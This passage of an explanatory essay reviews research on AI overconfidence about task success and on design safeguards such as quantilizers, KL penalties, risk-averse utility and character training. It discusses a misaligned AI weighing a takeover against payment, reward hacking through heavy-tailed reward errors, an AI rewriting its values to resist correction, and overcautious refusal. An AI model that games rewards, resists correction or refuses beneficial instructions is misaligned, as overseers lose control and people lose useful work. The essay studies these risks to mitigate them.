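Longer tasks show even larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 software problems that each required changes to several files on average. A separate copy of the same model then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last two columns below apply the terms of Barkan and colleagues' contracts to these results:

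| Model | Estimated success | Actual success | Expected profit on its own estimate | Actual average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | $0.46 | −$0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | $0.54 | −$0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | $0.22 | −$0.46 |

Seeing the finished work didn't improve the estimates. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated future successes from failures slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. The inside view misleads people in much the same way when they have a detailed plan. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. Its estimate rose to 82% after it read the code, but the code failed.

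Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% when three-quarters was done, which is below the true success rate. It fell about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on those it failed. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models instead grew more confident as they worked through a different set of software tasks. In that test, models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

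Agreement between models was little help either, because they were making the same mistake and three predictions gave hardly more information than one. Before the work began, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Whether a record of results corrects the error

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. After every contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded and how much it had earned so far. The instructions warned that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. The feedback gave the model something close to an ideal reference class, its own recent results on similar tasks.

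The record helped only some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and kept earning about nothing. No model fully corrected itself, and all still predicted success more than half the time on average.

The models that improved did so mainly by starting to decline the contracts they were least sure of. They got barely better at predicting which tasks they could do. Because they were risk-averse, a small drop in confidence made them decline many more contracts. A model never found out whether it would have succeeded at a contract it declined, so one that became too cautious would get little evidence of its mistake.

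Someone other than the model can correct its estimates of success. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates with a formula fitted to actual outcomes, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates fell from 42 percentage points to 1. The best prompt they tried, which asked the reviewing model to look for bugs, reduced the gap only to 30 points.

Rescaling doesn't help a user choose between tasks, however. In random pairs of one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the success the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rescaled estimates must therefore all be fairly close to the base rate of 35%. Kahneman and Tversky's formula leads to the same result, since it returns the class average when a forecaster can't tell one case from another. A user who trusts that base rate should accept such tasks only if a success is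 worth at least $1.86 for every dollar a failure costs.

For the other two models, searching for bugs seemed to supply some new information. It lowered their estimates more for failed work than for successful work, though with 100 tasks this could also be chance. In one case, a model reviewed a one-line fix that turned out to fail. When asked only whether the fix was correct, it gave a probability of 85%. When instructed to find problems, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing field, and gave 25%.

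### Asking for a base rate

An easier remedy is to tell the model to take the outside view. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast real events, includes a prompt that requires the model to choose the best reference class and give a base rate that ignores anything unique to the question. The model then lists reasons why the true probability might be higher or lower. In the prompt's example, the reference class for an election is incumbents seeking re-election, and the base rate is 0.6.

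These steps resemble the start of Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, but the prompt tells the model to "come up with" a base rate, not to look one up. A base rate that the model recalls or invents may be as biased as its direct forecast. The model must also choose the reference class, with an instruction to do so carefully. For a question about a democracy going to war, the prompt recommends using the record of democracies rather than that of all countries.

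*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) concluded that the wording of a prompt is unlikely to improve forecasts much. It first compared 38 prompts, including some based on human psychology. A second study, which included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, compared combined prompts with others from AI developers and earlier research. Base rates could still help a little, and the models tested are now old. The conclusion also doesn't apply to supplying real data, which the successful corrections in people relied on.

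### Small gambles and real stakes

The contracts in these experiments paid imaginary dollars, and the poker prompt described the game as closed research and "not a real-money decision", so nobody lost anything when a model chose badly. A model has no savings to protect, so the stakes that matter are those of the people it acts for. Someone who lets an agent spend her money or change her software can't assume that it will take the same risks it took in the experiments. Real tasks differ from the experiments in much more than the order of two options, which was enough to change a conversational model's choice.

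The tested models also go out of date. Huang and colleagues included several from April 2026, but the newest in Barkan and colleagues' tests were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest in Ge and colleagues' were of similar age. Claude models became less overconfident on short programming tasks with each more capable version, while GPT and Llama models did not. Later models may therefore predict their own success better, but each one needs testing.

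Long shots remain the least studied gambles. The St. Petersburg game includes chances of one in a million and below, but a single bid doesn't show how much weight a model gave to each chance. The contracts had an even chance of success. None of these experiments tested whether outcomes to which a model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 happen about that often. Kaddour and colleagues had 100 tasks, and such a test would need tens of thousands of comparable ones.

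## How an AI system could be built to treat long shots

The way current models treat gambles is a by-product of training. A developer could instead decide how a system should treat long shots and design it accordingly. That decision matters more for systems that search more options, because a wider search makes it more likely that the top-ranked option owes its rank to an estimation error.

The table extends Smith and Winkler's example, in which every option is worth nothing, to longer lists and to heavy-tailed errors. It shows the average estimate of the option that looks best. The normal errors have a standard deviation of one. The heavy-tailed errors follow a power law, in which the chance of an error exceeding x falls roughly as 1/x².

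| Options searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 54 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,770 |

The optimizer's curse is mild when there are only three options, whatever the shape of the errors. But if there are a million options and the errors are heavy-tailed, maximising estimated value in effect selects the option whose value is most overestimated.

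A system that always follows the largest expected value will give in to whoever claims the largest stake, and so will every copy of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways in which optimising an imperfect measure goes wrong. They tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger, from choosing options that scored well by chance to attracting adversaries who manipulate the measure. Good results from a weak system are therefore limited evidence that a stronger one will do well.

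### Choosing at random from the better actions

In a 2016 workshop paper, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an alternative to maximising expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely she is to take each. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it comes closer to a maximiser.

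Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the main guarantee. The actions that remain had a combined probability of q, so rescaling them to add up to 1 divides each probability by q. For any action,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ base probability ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the action's hidden cost and adding up over all actions gives

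expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ expected cost under the base distribution ÷ q

Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an action that does $1 billion of damage, and the system's utility function overlooks the damage. The expected damage from her choice is $1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing that action, so its expected damage is at most $100,000. A maximiser would choose the action every time if it had the highest estimated utility. The quantilizer's bound holds even if the designers don't know which action is harmful.

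The quantilizer's guarantees require the hidden effects to be costs. If these effects could also be benefits of any size, a person's average might look acceptable only because great benefits offset great harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey shows that in this case only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed rewards. In one, a version of pinball, a player could score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser exploited the flaw in every game. The quantilizers did better than the maximiser, but in two games they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players. One of those two was pinball, the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. In the third game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation.

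The bound also weakens when a system makes several choices in a row. If it quantilizes ten successive actions with q = 0.01, a disastrous sequence can become up to 10²⁰ (100¹⁰) times as likely as it would be if the person were acting. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this, but requires a distribution of complete plans that designers can trust.

Choosing that distribution is difficult in the same way as choosing a reference class, because someone must decide whose actions count and in which situations. But a forecaster uses past outcomes to correct an estimate, whereas a quantilizer leaves the estimates alone and uses typical actions to limit the choice. Suppose a grant-making system considers 10,000 grants that a careful donor would be equally likely to make. With q = 0.01, it picks at random from the 100 grants with the highest estimates, so one long shot with an absurd estimate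 has at most a 1% chance of funding. If 60 of those 100 are long shots with inflated estimates, the system will probably fund one of them, whereas a base rate could have corrected all 60 estimates.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models already use a looser restriction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give answers that score well on a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. To stop it from exploiting errors in those predictions, developers commonly maximise

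expected reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the divergence is an average, training can make a very rare output many times more likely while adding little to the penalty, provided the output stays rare.

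Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that heavy-tailed errors in the reward can defeat this penalty. Suppose the original model has a 1 in t² chance of producing an output with a reward above t. Training could raise the chance of a reward above 1 million from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10,000. That adds at least 100 to the expected reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0017. Getting at least the same gain from rewards above 1 billion takes a divergence of only about 0.000002. If these rewards come from errors, the measured reward can rise without limit while people get answers no better than before.

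With a light tail, the penalty works much better. If the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, raising the expected reward by 100 in the same way requires a divergence of about 100. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising the flawed reward can produce large gains in true value.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 rules out the trick because it can make an output at most 100 times more likely, and the trick requires a factor of 100 million. But the quantilizer may achieve little, because Kwa and colleagues also prove that if heavy-tailed errors are independent of a true value with a lighter tail, outputs selected for extremely high reward are on average no better than ordinary ones.

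They found mostly light tails in two open reward models. A search for high-scoring nonsense turned up text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The failure they describe therefore seems unlikely for those models. Rewards based on something like investment returns could have heavier tails, and then a bounded reward would be safer.

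### Risk aversion over resources

A developer can also bound what the system itself values. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar or unit of computing power less than the last, as a safeguard in case a system ends up with goals that nobody intended. For a system with such goals, seizing control of the world is a gamble with a vast payoff. If it is risk-neutral and gives itself a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate.

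Their example of a risk-averse system has the utility function

utility = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars. Since utility can't exceed 1, a 50% chance of seizing everything, with nothing if it fails, is worth at most 0.5. If the system thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

A payment of $394 is enough, which is about 10 cents a day if the system discounts the future at 10% a year. A risk-neutral system with the same beliefs would require 98% of the universe. The risk-averse system gives more weight to whether an offer is credible than to how large it is, so it would choose $394 offered with 51% credibility over an outsider's offer of the universe with 50% credibility. It would also refuse to give a mugger $5 unless it thought his promise had at least a 4.9% chance of coming true.

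This form of utility avoids the problem of ancient Egypt because adding the same amount to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. Trainers can work out which choice to reward without knowing the system's estimate of its own wealth.

A system with this curve would find threats harder to resist than promises. If it had $10,000, it would pay about $7,200 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. Forethought acknowledges that a risk-averse system that cared only about human welfare might also refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of catastrophe, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefer systems that follow instructions within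 constraints.

A system that is too risk-averse would also choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating. No payment would persuade a system to cooperate if it considers a successful takeover more likely than getting paid. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that paying risk-averse systems to cooperate would remove early warnings, because systems would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that people could pay a system to reveal its bad goals, which would give a warning without the damage.

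Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, but it has to work on enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on low stakes and tested it on imaginary astronomical ones. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training, compared with about 70% after the best training methods and 39% after the weakest. Risk aversion evidently carries over to some extent, but even with the best methods, a system that still gambles about 30% of the time is not safe.

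Another way to make a model risk-averse is to train it to raise the average reward of its worst outputs, say the worst 5%, instead of the average of all of them. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to adjust the degree of caution without retraining. Applied to the donor's choice, a 5% setting gives the 1% chance of 50,000 units a score of zero, however large the prize, but it also gives zero to a 90% chance of 50,000. With a 50% setting, the 90% chance scores 40,000 and the 1% chance still scores zero, so it separates the two gambles much better.

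### Written guidance

Developers also write documents that describe in ordinary language how they want models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Forethought loosely describes AI companies' current aim as getting models to follow instructions within constraints. It suggests writing risk aversion into such documents and training models on them.

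Written guidance can cover matters that are hard to put into a formula. It could tell a model to ask a person before taking any irreversible step, however persuasive the argument for it. This would work like Karnofsky's fixed limit on the weight of any one argument. But words such as "irreversible" need interpretation, and a model may not follow the guidance.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with twelve short constitutions. Each combined first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", with the utility function from Thornley and MacAskill's example. The researchers put a constitution in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to respond as the first would, but without the constitution in its prompt. All four models they tried followed the constitution easily when it was in the prompt.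 After training, the two Gemma models did about as well without it, while the two Qwen models improved much less on average.

Constitutions written as statements about character worked better than step-by-step procedures in all four models, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The best constitutions gave the Qwen models a preference that held up when the questions changed form. These models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on risk-averse choices. On Gemma, direct training did as well or better. The training also had the unintended effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, so a developer would have to test for side effects as well as caution.

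### An agent that changes its own utility function

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might make itself immune to Pascal's mugging. In their example, an AI that values only paperclips could change its utility function so that giving in to a mugger's threat to destroy paperclips would no longer maximise utility.

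The AI would make this change only if it expected a better result by its present values. For that, other agents' actions must matter to it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function, so that muggers realise threats are useless and stop making them. An AI far more powerful than other agents would have little reason to change.

This solution works better against threats than against promises. If a mugger promises a vast reward, as Bostrom's does, becoming immune only makes the AI give up something its present values favour. Immunity also doesn't deter a threatener who can't observe it. If the AI assigns any real probability to such a being, refusing may still seem to risk an astronomical loss. Miller and colleagues add that blackmail is hard to define, since a barista also withholds the coffee until the customer pays. An AI that can rewrite its values to resist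 muggers might also rewrite them to resist correction by its developers.

### The cost of caution

All these restrictions can prevent large benefits. A quantilizer limits the chance of rare successes as well as rare disasters. If a person would think of a cure once in a million attempts, a system with q = 0.01 would choose it at most once in 10,000. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they restrict a system's planning everywhere and so reduce performance too much.

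Caution can also spread beyond the decisions it was meant for. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its risk appetite, and the added caution affected its economic forecasts. A biased forecast is a worse problem than a cautious choice, because the user can't correct it simply by applying her own attitude to risk.

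One reply is that a system can recommend a long shot without acting on it, leaving a person to check the estimate, look for similar cases and decide. This preserves much of the benefit when there is time to check and the system can explain its reasons, but not when a decision must be made in seconds. Thornley and MacAskill add that a system can be cautious with its own resources and still take risks for its user. They compare it to a hedge fund trader whose bonus leads him to bet more boldly with the fund's money than he would with his own.

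Inaction can also be a gamble. A system that runs a power grid and shuts down whenever it is unsure may cause the blackout it was trying to avoid. Developers therefore need to test whether a system refuses good gambles as well as whether it accepts bad ones. Dhoot and colleagues did this with gambles that their target agent would be nearly indifferent between taking and refusing. The larger Gemma model had learned caution very well by other measures, but it was too cautious on every one of these gambles.
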